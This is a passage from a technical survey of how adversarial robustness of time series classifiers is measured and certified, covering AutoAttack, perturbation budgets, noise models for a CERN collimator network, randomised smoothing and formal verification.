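The last model keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which values are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide to which changes will fool the model. Its developers designed it to stop gradient attacks, but it was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the model on most images. This model had the highest robust accuracy of the three in the original reports but has the lowest under AutoAttack.

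AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the paper's, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

AutoAttack is still used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 validation examples per model. But it requires considerable computation, with about 1,900 gradient steps and another 5,000 queries for each input that withstands every attack. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that evaluating the two models then at the top of a CIFAR-10 leaderboard would take 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics processor.

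Their own attack temporarily lets the change to the input exceed the budget, which helps the search escape dead ends, and then cuts it back to the permitted size. It succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, with about a sixteenth of the gradient computations. An AutoAttack score is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even for the kind of image model AutoAttack was built to test.

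Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which seems to rule out a standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) makes one workable by restricting the models. Its leaderboard accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. AutoAttack also flags results that may be too high, for example when a model's answers are random, and Croce and colleagues particularly welcome adaptive attacks on flagged models. A flagged high score deserves little trust without such an attack.

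### Problems with time series classifiers

AutoAttack cannot be run unchanged on every dataset in the UCR archive. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four, but ECG200, Coffee and yoga have only two. Dropping the targeted DLR attack removes the component that failed least severely on images, where it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks.

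An attack could instead use the plain difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one as its loss. In the one-measurement example, this loss is −s and its slope is −1,000, so the sign of the slope gives the attack the correct direction. Croce and Hein found that this loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but up to 21 points worse on individual models.

Differences between classifier families are a bigger obstacle, because the attack method can change which classifier looks more fragile. In Karim and colleagues' results on Wafer, FCN looked more fragile than 1-NN DTW when the attack used FCN's gradients, but less fragile when the attacks on both used a student model. Larger changes to the input may also have contributed to the first result.

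A benchmark that applied PGD to ResNet but a transferred attack to ROCKET or HIVE-COTE would bias its ranking in this way. If it followed the leaderboard's entry rule instead, it would exclude MiniRocket, whose gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and some of the archive's most accurate methods.

Running the same gradient-free attack on every classifier is fairer, but the attack can still be stronger against some classifiers than others. Square Attack needs scores that respond to small changes in the input. A neural network provides them, but an ensemble of decision trees may return the same scores over a wide region, and standard 1-NN DTW returns only a label. Label-only methods such as the Boundary Attack work on any classifier, but they need many more queries because they start from a misclassified input and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

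The best evidence would come from an attack tailored to each family. For MiniRocket, an attacker could adapt BPDA by replacing the jump in each filter's count of positive values with a steep but smooth curve when computing the gradient, and using the real MiniRocket to check the label. Athalye and colleagues found that their attacks became much weaker or useless when they used an approximation for the model's answers as well as for the gradient.

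A white-box attacker has another way to attack 1-NN DTW, because the attacker knows its training series. Let d_same be the distance from the test series x to the nearest training series of the correct class, and d_other the distance to the nearest one of any other class. The classifier mislabels x when d_same exceeds d_other, so the attacker can use d_same − d_other as the loss to maximize. When the alignment between two series is fixed, the distance depends smoothly on the matched points, so the attacker can take a gradient step and then recompute the alignment.

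An even simpler search moves x towards a training series t from another class:

x′ = x + λ · (t − x), with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 1 the altered series equals t and gets the same label. Repeatedly halving the interval finds a smaller λ at which the label changes. This needs only a few dozen predictions and no gradient. The size of x′ − x at this λ is an upper limit on the minimal perturbation, though usually far above it. An evaluator who reports a larger distance for this classifier has certainly used too weak an attack.

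### A defence that reverses the trend

Besides their attack, Liu and Luo propose a defence for time series classifiers that leaves the classifier unchanged and alters only the confidences it reports. A score-based attacker watches the margin, which is the confidence in the originally predicted class minus the highest confidence in any other class. When the margin falls below zero, the label has changed. The defence makes the margin appear to rise whenever it falls slightly.

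To do this it divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, 0.05 long in the experiments, and reflects each margin about the midpoint of its interval:

reported margin = midpoint − α · (true margin − midpoint), with α = 1

Suppose an attacker's change lowers the true margin from 0.64 to 0.61. Both values lie between 0.60 and 0.65, and reflecting them about the midpoint, 0.625, gives 0.61 and 0.64. The attacker therefore sees the margin rise and is likely to discard a change that was working. Larger movements keep their direction, so an honest user still gets roughly the right confidence.

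Liu and Luo tested the defence with InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on four UCR datasets. Without the defence, their attack at ε = 0.05 succeeded on 40.27% of the series in OSULeaf, a dataset of leaf outlines. The defence stopped 91.24% of those successes, reducing the attack's success rate to about 3.5%. It was much less effective on two other datasets at ε = 0.15, where more than half of the successful attacks needed at most four queries. In such cases the first random change often altered the label, so the attacker did not need to follow a trend. Liu and Luo acknowledge this limitation.

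They report defence results only against their own attack and don't test an adaptive attack, although one is easy to design. The reflected margin stays in the same interval as the true one, so an attacker who knows the interval length can reflect it back. For example, if the reported margin is 0.61 and the interval's midpoint is 0.625, the true margin is 0.64. The recovered values would be approximate, because the defence reaches its target margin by optimisation and also tries to preserve the highest confidence. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that attackers know how a defence works, since its design is unlikely to stay secret.

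An attacker could also ignore the confidences. The defence preserves the predicted labels, so a label-only attack works as before, and adversarial examples computed on a substitute network still transfer. A white-box attack on InceptionTime gives the same robust accuracy with or without the defence. The fall from 40.27% to 3.5% on OSULeaf therefore measures how well the defence hinders one search method, and a benchmark that counted it as robustness would give a classifier a better score just because its adversarial examples were harder to find.

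## What counts as a small change to a time series?

Even a perfect attack measures robustness only against the changes that the evaluator allows. Many studies of time series classifiers took their limit on the size of a change from work on images, where a small norm is easy to justify. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a change of 8/255 means the same in every photograph, and anyone can confirm that an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In most datasets in the UCR archive, the values have no fixed range, and most people can't confirm that an altered series still belongs to its original class.

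### Has the true class changed?

An altered series is evidence against a classifier only if it still belongs to its original class. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used a dataset from outside the archive where people can check this by eye, made up of 20,000 trajectories of digits written in the air. Their attack changed the InceptionTime network's predictions on 82.9% of the series, and the altered digits look the same as the originals. Plots of engine recordings or food spectra don't allow this check, because few people could name their class even before the attack.

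Pialla and colleagues therefore used 1-NN DTW as a substitute test of whether the attack had changed a series' true class. On 18 of the 21 archive datasets they name, it gave most series the same label before and after the attack. On the other three (EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian), it put every altered series into a single class, so they conclude that the attack had changed the true class.

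That conclusion is doubtful. Small changes are unlikely to turn every kind of eye movement into the same one, and adversarial examples can fool 1-NN DTW too. All three datasets were also added to the archive in 2018, when some datasets were added without normalisation, so a mismatch in scale might explain the result. The reassuring result for the other 18 datasets is also weak evidence, because the changes were aimed at InceptionTime and may simply not have transferred to 1-NN DTW.

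Whether people notice a change is a separate matter. Clinicians in Han and colleagues' study picked out most of the recordings altered by ordinary PGD, although a visible artefact need not change a diagnosis. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) shows overlapping plots of original and altered UCR series and concludes that changes made by FGSM and PGD "will go unnoticed by a human observer". In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) illustrate the opposite view by changing one pixel of a photograph by 37.72%, which is hard to see, and one point of an ECG200 trace by the same percentage, which is obvious.

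Both claims are based on a few plots, and whether a change is visible depends on the dataset and the scale of the plot. A zigzag of 0.1 standard deviations disappears in a noisy engine recording but stands out on a smooth spectrum.

### Length and units

A z-normalised series of m points has an ℓ2 size of √m, so a change of 0.1 at every point, which measures 0.1√m, is always 10% of it:

| Points (m) | ℓ2 size of the series | ℓ2 size of the change | Ratio |
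|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.90 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 96 | 9.80 | 0.98 | 10% |
| 720 | 26.83 | 2.68 | 10% |

The change is no larger relative to the series at 720 points than at 24, but an attack can still gain from the extra points. With a linear classifier, the attack can shift the weighted sum s = Σ wᵢxᵢ by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, as in the earlier example with 96 points. Scaling the weights so that Σwᵢ² = 1 changes no labels if the threshold is scaled too.

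If all the weights have the same size, each is ±1/√m and the attack shifts s by ε√m. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.49 at 24 points and 2.68 at 720. Suppose series of the same class differ from one another by independent random amounts at each point, with standard deviation 0.5. Within a class, s then also has a standard deviation of 0.5 at any length, because the squared weights sum to 1. The attack therefore shifts s by about one standard deviation at 24 points, but by more than five at 720.

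Whether the attack changes more labels in longer series depends on where the classes differ. If they differ by the same amount at every point, the gap between their scores also grows with √m, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to the gap. If they differ only in one short bump, the gap may not grow, and a classifier that spreads its weight over the whole series becomes easier to fool as the series gets longer. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' explanation of why short series resist attacks therefore holds only for some kinds of data.

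A fixed ℓ2 budget removes this effect for the linear classifier, because the largest shift is then the same at every length. But it allows less change per point in longer series. A budget of 0.98 would allow a typical change of 0.2 standard deviations per point in a series of 24 points and only 0.04 in a series of 720.

Units cause a further problem when series are not normalised. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of forecasting models, multiplies ε by the variance of each input to make series of different scales comparable. But variance is in squared units, so converting a recording from volts to millivolts multiplies its values by 1,000 and the allowed change by 1,000,000. The allowed change is then 1,000 times larger relative to the recording. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead avoids this.

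### A budget based on measured noise

Researchers could estimate the disturbances from real recordings for one classifier at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tests a convolutional network that helps operators align bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. Stray particles around the beams can damage equipment or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. The crystals steer these particles into an absorber, but only within a very narrow range of angles. Operators find the right angle by rotating a crystal while two monitors record beam losses. When the crystal is aligned, losses near it typically fall and losses at the absorber peak sharply.

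The network reads a sliding window of this two-channel recording and classifies it as "channeling" (the right angle), "partial well" (a weaker effect at a wrong angle) or "no channeling". Experts had labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans. The network's clean accuracy on the 296 test windows was 0.939. Fink and colleagues used attacks to find out whether plausible noise could make operators stop at a poor angle or miss the right one, and were not concerned with real attackers.

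Before the network receives a window, software z-normalises each channel and adds zeros at the front to bring the length to 630 points. Attack libraries normally change the network's input, which here is the preprocessed window. Fink and colleagues prove that any limit on the size of these changes, however small, still allows some that no real recording could produce. If an attack changes a single point of a normalised channel, the channel's mean is no longer 0, so normalisation could not have produced the altered window.

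For example, the series (1, 2, 3) normalises to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). An attack on the network's input could raise the middle value to 0.1, but if a sensor recorded (−1.22, 0.1, 1.22), the software would normalise it again and the network would receive (−1.26, 0.07, 1.19). An attack can also alter the zeros at the front, which no sensor recorded.

Fink and colleagues instead changed the recording itself, using a noise model with two parts. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both together. The change at time t in channel c is

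δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)]

where σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation in that window, and the attack chooses every u and v between −1 and 1. Both channels share u, but each has its own v. The researchers derived the two limits from noise in normal recordings and describe them as a cautious upper bound.

The shared part matters a great deal for this classifier. An ordinary ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 would let an attack raise one channel by 0.12 standard deviations and lower the other by the same amount, a difference of 0.24. Under the noise model, the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. The evidence for the right angle is one channel falling while the other rises, so the ordinary budget allows the changes that could best imitate or hide it.

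To run PGD under these rules, they added the noise model and the preprocessing to the front of the network as an extra layer. They also ran simplified attacks for comparison, then rebuilt each attack's candidates as recordings and checked whether the complete system changed its prediction. Foolbox and ART are two widely used attack libraries:

| Attack | Library | Robust accuracy reported | After the check |
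|---|---|---|---|
| Full preprocessing and noise model | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full preprocessing and noise model | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Changes to the added zeros allowed | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| ℓ∞ budget, preprocessing respected | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| ℓ∞ budget, preprocessing ignored | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

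The naive attack in the last row appeared to fool the network on more than 90% of the windows, but most of its candidates failed the check. Ignoring the preprocessing made the network look far too fragile, which is the opposite of the error caused by gradient masking, where a model looks too robust.

The checked figures of 0.669 and 0.767 are puzzlingly below 0.794. Fink and colleagues say the check covers the added zeros and the limit for each channel, so it may have accepted changes that break the link between the two channels. If it did enforce that link, the attack on the full system missed valid adversarial examples and 0.794 is too high. The two libraries' results also differ by 4.4 points, or 13 windows, although both ran PGD with the same settings, and the lower figure is the better estimate.

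These scores measure stability, so they include windows the network misclassified from the start. The initial error rate was 0.061, so the share of windows that the network labels correctly throughout is between 0.733 and 0.794. The score also depends heavily on the noise estimate. It was 0.872 with half the noise and 0.392 with twice the noise. Further training on adversarial examples raised all three figures.

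### Changes that last across windows

Operators look at how the predicted probabilities develop over a whole scan, so one wrong window may do little harm. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, and the noise at a given moment must be the same in every window that includes it. Separate attacks on two windows can violate this constraint by raising a measurement in one window and lowering the same measurement in the next.

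Fink and colleagues require the change to each time step to be the same in every window that contains it. They call a run of misclassified windows that meets this rule an adversarial sequence, and treat a run of only one window as spurious. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the same rule to forecasting models.

A first test searched for one change to a complete recording that would mislead the network on as many as possible of the windows numbered 190 to 205. The network's answer in this region switched from "channeling" to "partial well", and the probabilities moved smoothly from window to window, although the search did not require this. An operator who relied on these outputs could miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan. The test used one recording, so it gives no estimate of how often such sequences of wrong answers exist.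 It also can't show that a given sequence is as long as possible, which would require proving that no allowed value of the next measurement extends it.

### Other definitions of small

Evaluators who test classifiers on a hundred datasets rarely have noise measurements for each one, so researchers have looked for more general definitions of a small change. *GENADA* (2026), which presents a new attack, names smoothness, dependence between time steps and feasibility in the application as constraints that matter more for sequences than for images or text.

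A simple series shows how much the definitions differ. Take eight points that are all 0 except for a peak of 1 at the fourth, and alter them in three ways:

| Measure | Zigzag of ±0.1 | Every point raised by 0.1 | Peak moved one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 size | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Roughness of the change | 0.16 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Warping distance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
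| Change in mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in standard deviation | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

**Smoothness.** The two norms cannot tell the zigzag from the uniform rise, but a person looking at a plot easily can. Pialla and colleagues measure roughness as the average of (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)², which is 0 for a straight line. Their smooth attack looks for the change r that minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · Σ|rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

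The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and the last term penalises jumps between neighbouring points. All three weights were 1 in the main experiments.

On the 128 UCR datasets, the smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM at ε = 0.1 and usually made smaller changes in the ℓ2 norm. Without the penalty on jumps, the same attack succeeded more often on almost every dataset. In one example from the Beef dataset, the smooth attack made the largest change in the ℓ2 norm of all the attacks compared, yet Pialla and colleagues judged it the only change the naked eye would miss. They did not test this on other observers. They did train a small network to spot altered series, and it was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

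They then retrained InceptionTime with smooth adversarial examples. The attack's success rate fell on 122 datasets and reached zero on 72 of them. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack penalises large changes and may have stopped before finding one that would have fooled the model.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) argues for changing only part of a series, since people notice a change more easily when it covers the whole series. The changed part probably has to be a stretch of points. Pialla and colleagues note that a change to a single point must be extreme, and therefore obvious, to have much effect.

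A smooth change can also alter the true class of a series. In an electrocardiogram, a smooth rise in the segment after the main spike can be a sign of a heart attack.

**Warping distance.** Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, argue that norms rarely capture the similarity of time series, which may contain sparse peaks or shifts in time. DTW keeps the smallest total distance over all permitted alignments π, so the moved peak in the table costs nothing. They use a related measure, the global alignment kernel (GAK), which combines all the alignments:

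D_GAK = −ν · log Σ exp(−d_π / ν)

Here d_π is the total distance under alignment π, and ν sets how strongly the best alignments dominate. Unlike DTW, this measure is differentiable, so gradient-based training can use it directly. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series length, so the researchers instead sample a fixed number of alignments at each step. They report that networks trained this way were more robust than those trained with earlier methods. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022), the same three researchers base an attack on DTW distance.

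GAK is hard to use as a budget. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that it lies below the DTW distance by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments. That number grows exponentially with the length of the series, so the possible gap grows roughly in proportion to the length. The GAK distance from a series to itself is also negative, unless the series has only one point.

Using DTW distance also doesn't ensure that a small change preserves the true class. DTW can leave the time axis unchanged, so the DTW distance can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the two series. A limit on DTW distance therefore allows every change that the same limit on this sum would allow, and also allows shifts in time. Shifts are harmless if a gesture may start at any moment, but in a food spectrum a shifted peak means absorption at a different wavelength, and possibly a different substance.

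**Statistical features.** Belkhouja and Doppa (2023), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limit how far an attack may move summary features such as the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of the values are. Their method, TSA-STAT, alters a series through a polynomial:

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

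with separate coefficients for each point. They prove that such polynomials reach more adversarial examples than additive changes do. For a single series this can't be an advantage, since an additive change can turn it into any other series. It can help when an attacker wants one transformation that works on many series, which is one of the uses they test.

They also argue that norm-bounded changes can move a series into another class, so training on the changed series confuses the classifier. As support, they report higher clean accuracy after training on TSA-STAT examples than on norm-bounded ones. This evidence is indirect, because training can help or hurt accuracy for other reasons.

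Limits on the three features named above can't guarantee that the class stays the same either. These features ignore the order of the points, so an attack could shuffle an entire heartbeat without changing any of them. In a z-normalised series, the mean and standard deviation are already fixed. The limits are meaningful only if some of the chosen features depend on order. The method also provides certificates, which are limits on how much the features can change within which the prediction provably stays the same.

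**Closeness to the class.** Wang and colleagues compare the altered series x′ with whole classes. For a series from class i that the classifier now assigns to class j, their camouflage coefficient is

C = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

where m is the average series of a class and d is the mean distance of its members from that average. Below 1, the altered series is relatively closer to its original class. Above 1, by their own account, the attack "somewhat fails".

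Their attack, TSFool, targets recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time. It looks for a series that the network mislabels even though it resembles its own class. It then takes the nearest correctly labelled series from that class, moves it towards the mislabelled one until the label is about to change, and adds a little noise to change it. On ten UCR datasets, the average coefficient was 0.81 for TSFool, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM. Boundary Attack made smaller changes than TSFool, but its coefficient of 0.88 means they were less well hidden by this measure.

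In a test described in the appendix to *TSFool*, 65 volunteers saw seven altered ECG200 traces, each plotted against its original class and the class the network had assigned. The majority matched five traces to the original class and two to the wrong one, even though TSFool's average coefficient on this dataset was only 0.63. The volunteers also compared each TSFool trace with a PGD trace made from the same original, and they judged the TSFool trace a better fit to the original class in all seven cases. They were judging the shapes of the curves, which is easier than judging whether a patient has had a heart attack.

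The average coefficient also obscures a failure on DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, a dataset of finger-bone outlines. TSFool changed 87.9% of the labels there, but its coefficient was 1.60, well above the limit of 1. In other datasets, the class averages may be misleading. For example, if gestures start at different times, their average can be a flat curve that resembles none of them.

TSFool's success rate can't be converted into robust accuracy, because the standard version attacks only series that lie near a suitable mislabelled one. Wang and colleagues offer an extended version without this restriction.

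## What can be guaranteed rather than tested?

Whatever changes an evaluator allows, a stronger attack may still lower the measured robust accuracy. A proof does not have this weakness. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the classifier's label provably does not change. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For the same classifier, norm and budget,

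certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Suppose that, at a budget of 0.5, a proof guarantees correct labels for 40 of 100 series and an attack leaves 55 correctly labelled. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%. The lower limit can establish that one classifier is more robust than another, which attacks alone cannot do. For example, a classifier with a certified accuracy of 60% is certainly more robust at that budget than one an attack has reduced to 55%.

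For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the exact radius within which the prediction cannot change. For large networks, researchers mostly use conservative methods, which may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists. Low certified accuracy can therefore result from a weak proof method rather than a weak classifier.

### A vote over noisy copies

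Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works with any classifier f. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived its radius in the ℓ2 norm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the series and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every point.
2. Let f label each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the most votes.
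3. From the vote counts, compute a lower limit pA on the winning label's true share and an upper limit pB on the share of any other label.
4. Compute the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.4, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.2 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.51. A z-normalised series of 128 points has an ℓ2 norm of about 11.3, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 4.5% of that norm. The noise typically has a norm of 4.5, almost nine times the radius. If an attacker changes every point by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.045 per point, less than half the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used.

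The proof considers the worst classifier that would produce the same votes. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its winning share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves at least 70% of the votes with the original label, and a change of 0.51 lowers that guaranteed minimum to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

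The guarantee applies only to g, the classifier that takes the vote. The original network f is as fragile as before, so a user who wants the certified behaviour has to run the vote for every prediction.

The guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance per input of certifying too large a radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA at this confidence is about 0.867, and the radius in the example falls to 0.45. Even if every copy agrees, the certified radius is only about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

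When the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, and certified accuracy counts this as a failure. In daily use, when the vote uses fewer copies, an attacker can exploit this rule with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. Such a change can bring the vote close to a tie, so that g often abstains even though its label has not changed.

### Smoothing on the UCR archive

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on time series in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. They used six UCR datasets and smoothed three networks: InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN (which is partly recurrent) and MACNN (which uses attention to weight parts of its input). They trained each network with noise and certified it at the same noise level. For certification they used 1,000 noisy copies of each input and an older formula, which gives smaller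 radii than Cohen and colleagues' formula for the same vote shares.

Results for a single smoothed InceptionTime network on two datasets show how much depends on the data:

| Noise σ | ChlorineConcentration, accuracy | Mean radius | CBF, accuracy | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 99.9% | 0.248 |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 0.188 | 100.0% | 0.494 |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 100.0% | 0.979 |
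| 0.8 | 56.1% | 0.816 | 99.7% | 1.576 |
| 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 93.1% | 2.051 |

On CBF, a simulated dataset, the network loses little accuracy under heavy noise. Its mean radius is close to 2.5σ up to σ = 0.4, so the number of copies probably limits the radius more than the classifier does. On ChlorineConcentration, a sensor dataset with three classes, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers accuracy by more than 22 points, and the mean radius is still only 0.243.

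The mean radius is a poor score on its own. At σ = 1.6 it is larger on ChlorineConcentration than on CBF, although Dong and colleagues call ChlorineConcentration the most vulnerable of the six datasets. A classifier that gave nearly every series the same label could produce both the large radii and the 55% accuracy. The reported mean also can't include wrong predictions as zeros, because the correctly labelled series would then need an average radius of 5.9, or 3.7σ, far above what 1,000 copies can certify. Reporting certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids the problem.

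Dong and colleagues wanted larger radii without the cost of a deep ensemble, which here averages five separately trained networks. They trained one network on series with about 10% of the points set to zero, then averaged its outputs over five fixed patterns of zeros, called masks. This took about a fifth of the ensemble's training time. The masks remove either scattered points or whole stretches. For InceptionTime at σ = 0.4, the mean radii, with accuracy in brackets, were:

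| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | Scattered masks | Stretch masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |

Masks more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration, but on SyntheticControl they lowered the radius and the accuracy. At σ = 1.6, scattered masks cut InceptionTime's accuracy on SyntheticControl from 98.7% to 45.0%. The paper's claim that ensembles do better "in almost every case" is therefore too strong for the masked versions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that masks hurt LSTM-FCN, and suggest that recurrent networks are more sensitive to missing values.

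They also attacked the classifiers with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. On ChlorineConcentration, attacks with a budget of 0.25, or about 0.02 standard deviations per point, succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended network. Smoothing at σ = 0.4 lowered the rate to 55% for a single network and 24% with scattered masks. At a budget of 1, neither version gave much protection, with rates of 96% and 84%. On CricketX at the same budget, smoothing a single network lowered the rate from 67% to 32%, and the deep ensemble had the lowest rate, at 25%.

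### Guarantees for shifts and for sets of labels

An ℓ2 guarantee says little about shifts in time, which can be large in that norm. TSA-STAT certifies limits on statistical features instead. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, derive a certificate in DTW distance for anomaly detectors, which label each window of a recording as normal or anomalous. They start from an ℓ2 radius r obtained by smoothing. Let Δᵢ be the largest difference between point i and any point within the permitted shift, M the largest Δᵢ, and B = √(ΣΔᵢ²). The DTW radius is

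e = 0 if r ≤ B, and √(M² + r² − B²) − M otherwise

The eight-point series with a single peak, used earlier to compare definitions of a small change, shows how demanding this is. With shifts of one step, Δ is 1 at the peak and at both its neighbours, so B = 1.73. The ℓ2 radius must exceed 1.73 before the DTW radius rises above zero, but a flat series is only 1 away in ℓ2 distance, so a classifier certified this way would have to give both series the same label. The method suits slowly changing series better, because their neighbouring points differ less. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores under DTW-based attacks up to 18.7% better than those of detectors with ordinary ℓ2 certificates.

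Another approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels instead of one. It uses separate calibration examples to make the set large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) combines conformal prediction with smoothing, which it extends from added noise to arbitrary transformations. On a time series classifier from the car industry, the paper reports better resistance to perturbations than with standard conformal predictors.

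Certified accuracy doesn't fully describe a system that outputs sets of labels, because a set containing every label is never wrong, so the average set size matters too. The guaranteed probability that a set contains the true label also depends on the calibration data resembling the data in use. Chen, Ren and Cheng (2024) note in *Conformalized Time Series with Semantic Features* that time series can violate exchangeability, the underlying assumption that reordering the examples would not change their joint distribution. Their work concerns predictions over time, but classifiers of whole series face a similar problem when the source changes, for example from one patient to another.

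### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification tools can examine a network directly, without adding noise or taking a vote. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies one called Marabou to a system that detects faults in satellite reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Software converts measurements of spin and friction into histograms of changes in friction. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons, then use the histograms to detect two types of fault and grade their urgency.

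Marabou could check these networks completely, but not the Python code that computes the histograms. Longuet and colleagues therefore altered each recording ten times, computed the ten histograms and noted the lowest and highest value in every bin. Marabou then either proved that every histogram within those limits kept its label or returned one that did not.

The proof covers the network over that range, but not the whole system. An eleventh altered recording could fall outside the limits, and a counterexample inside them might be a histogram that no recording could produce. Using 100 altered recordings took roughly nine times as much computation and widened the range by only about 2%, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the range covers every altered recording.

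Removing up to half of the measurements made little difference for most fault classes, but rescaling the signal by more than 2% often prevented a proof that the urgency grade would stay the same. The networks were much more stable when the question was only whether a fault was present.

Z-normalisation would cancel such rescaling, but it would also discard information about absolute size and make verification harder. These tools handle linear operations such as subtracting the mean well, but dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear because the divisor depends on every point that the attacker may change.

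If each point in the series (1, 2, 3) can change by up to 0.1, the normalised last value, originally 1.22, can range from 1.14 to 1.30. A tool that bounds the point, the mean and the standard deviation separately ignores how they depend on each other and gets a range of 0.89 to 1.63. It then has to prove that the network is robust to many inputs that can't occur, and may fail for that reason alone. Freezing the mean and standard deviation makes the problem linear, but the proof then concerns a different system, as was true of Fink and colleagues' simplified attacks at CERN.

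Smoothing avoids the difficulty because its guarantee holds for any classifier f, including one that begins by normalising its input. The evaluator adds noise with the same σ to every raw recording, because the formula doesn't cover noise scaled to each recording's own standard deviation. If the evaluator instead adds the noise to an archive series that is already normalised, the radius applies only to changes made after normalisation.

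### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

Some robustness scores resemble certificates but prove nothing. CLEVER, introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a lower limit on the minimal perturbation without running an attack. It starts from the margin g(x), the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. If the gradient of g never exceeds L in size within some distance of x, the label can't change in favour of that other class until the input has moved by at least

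g(x) / L

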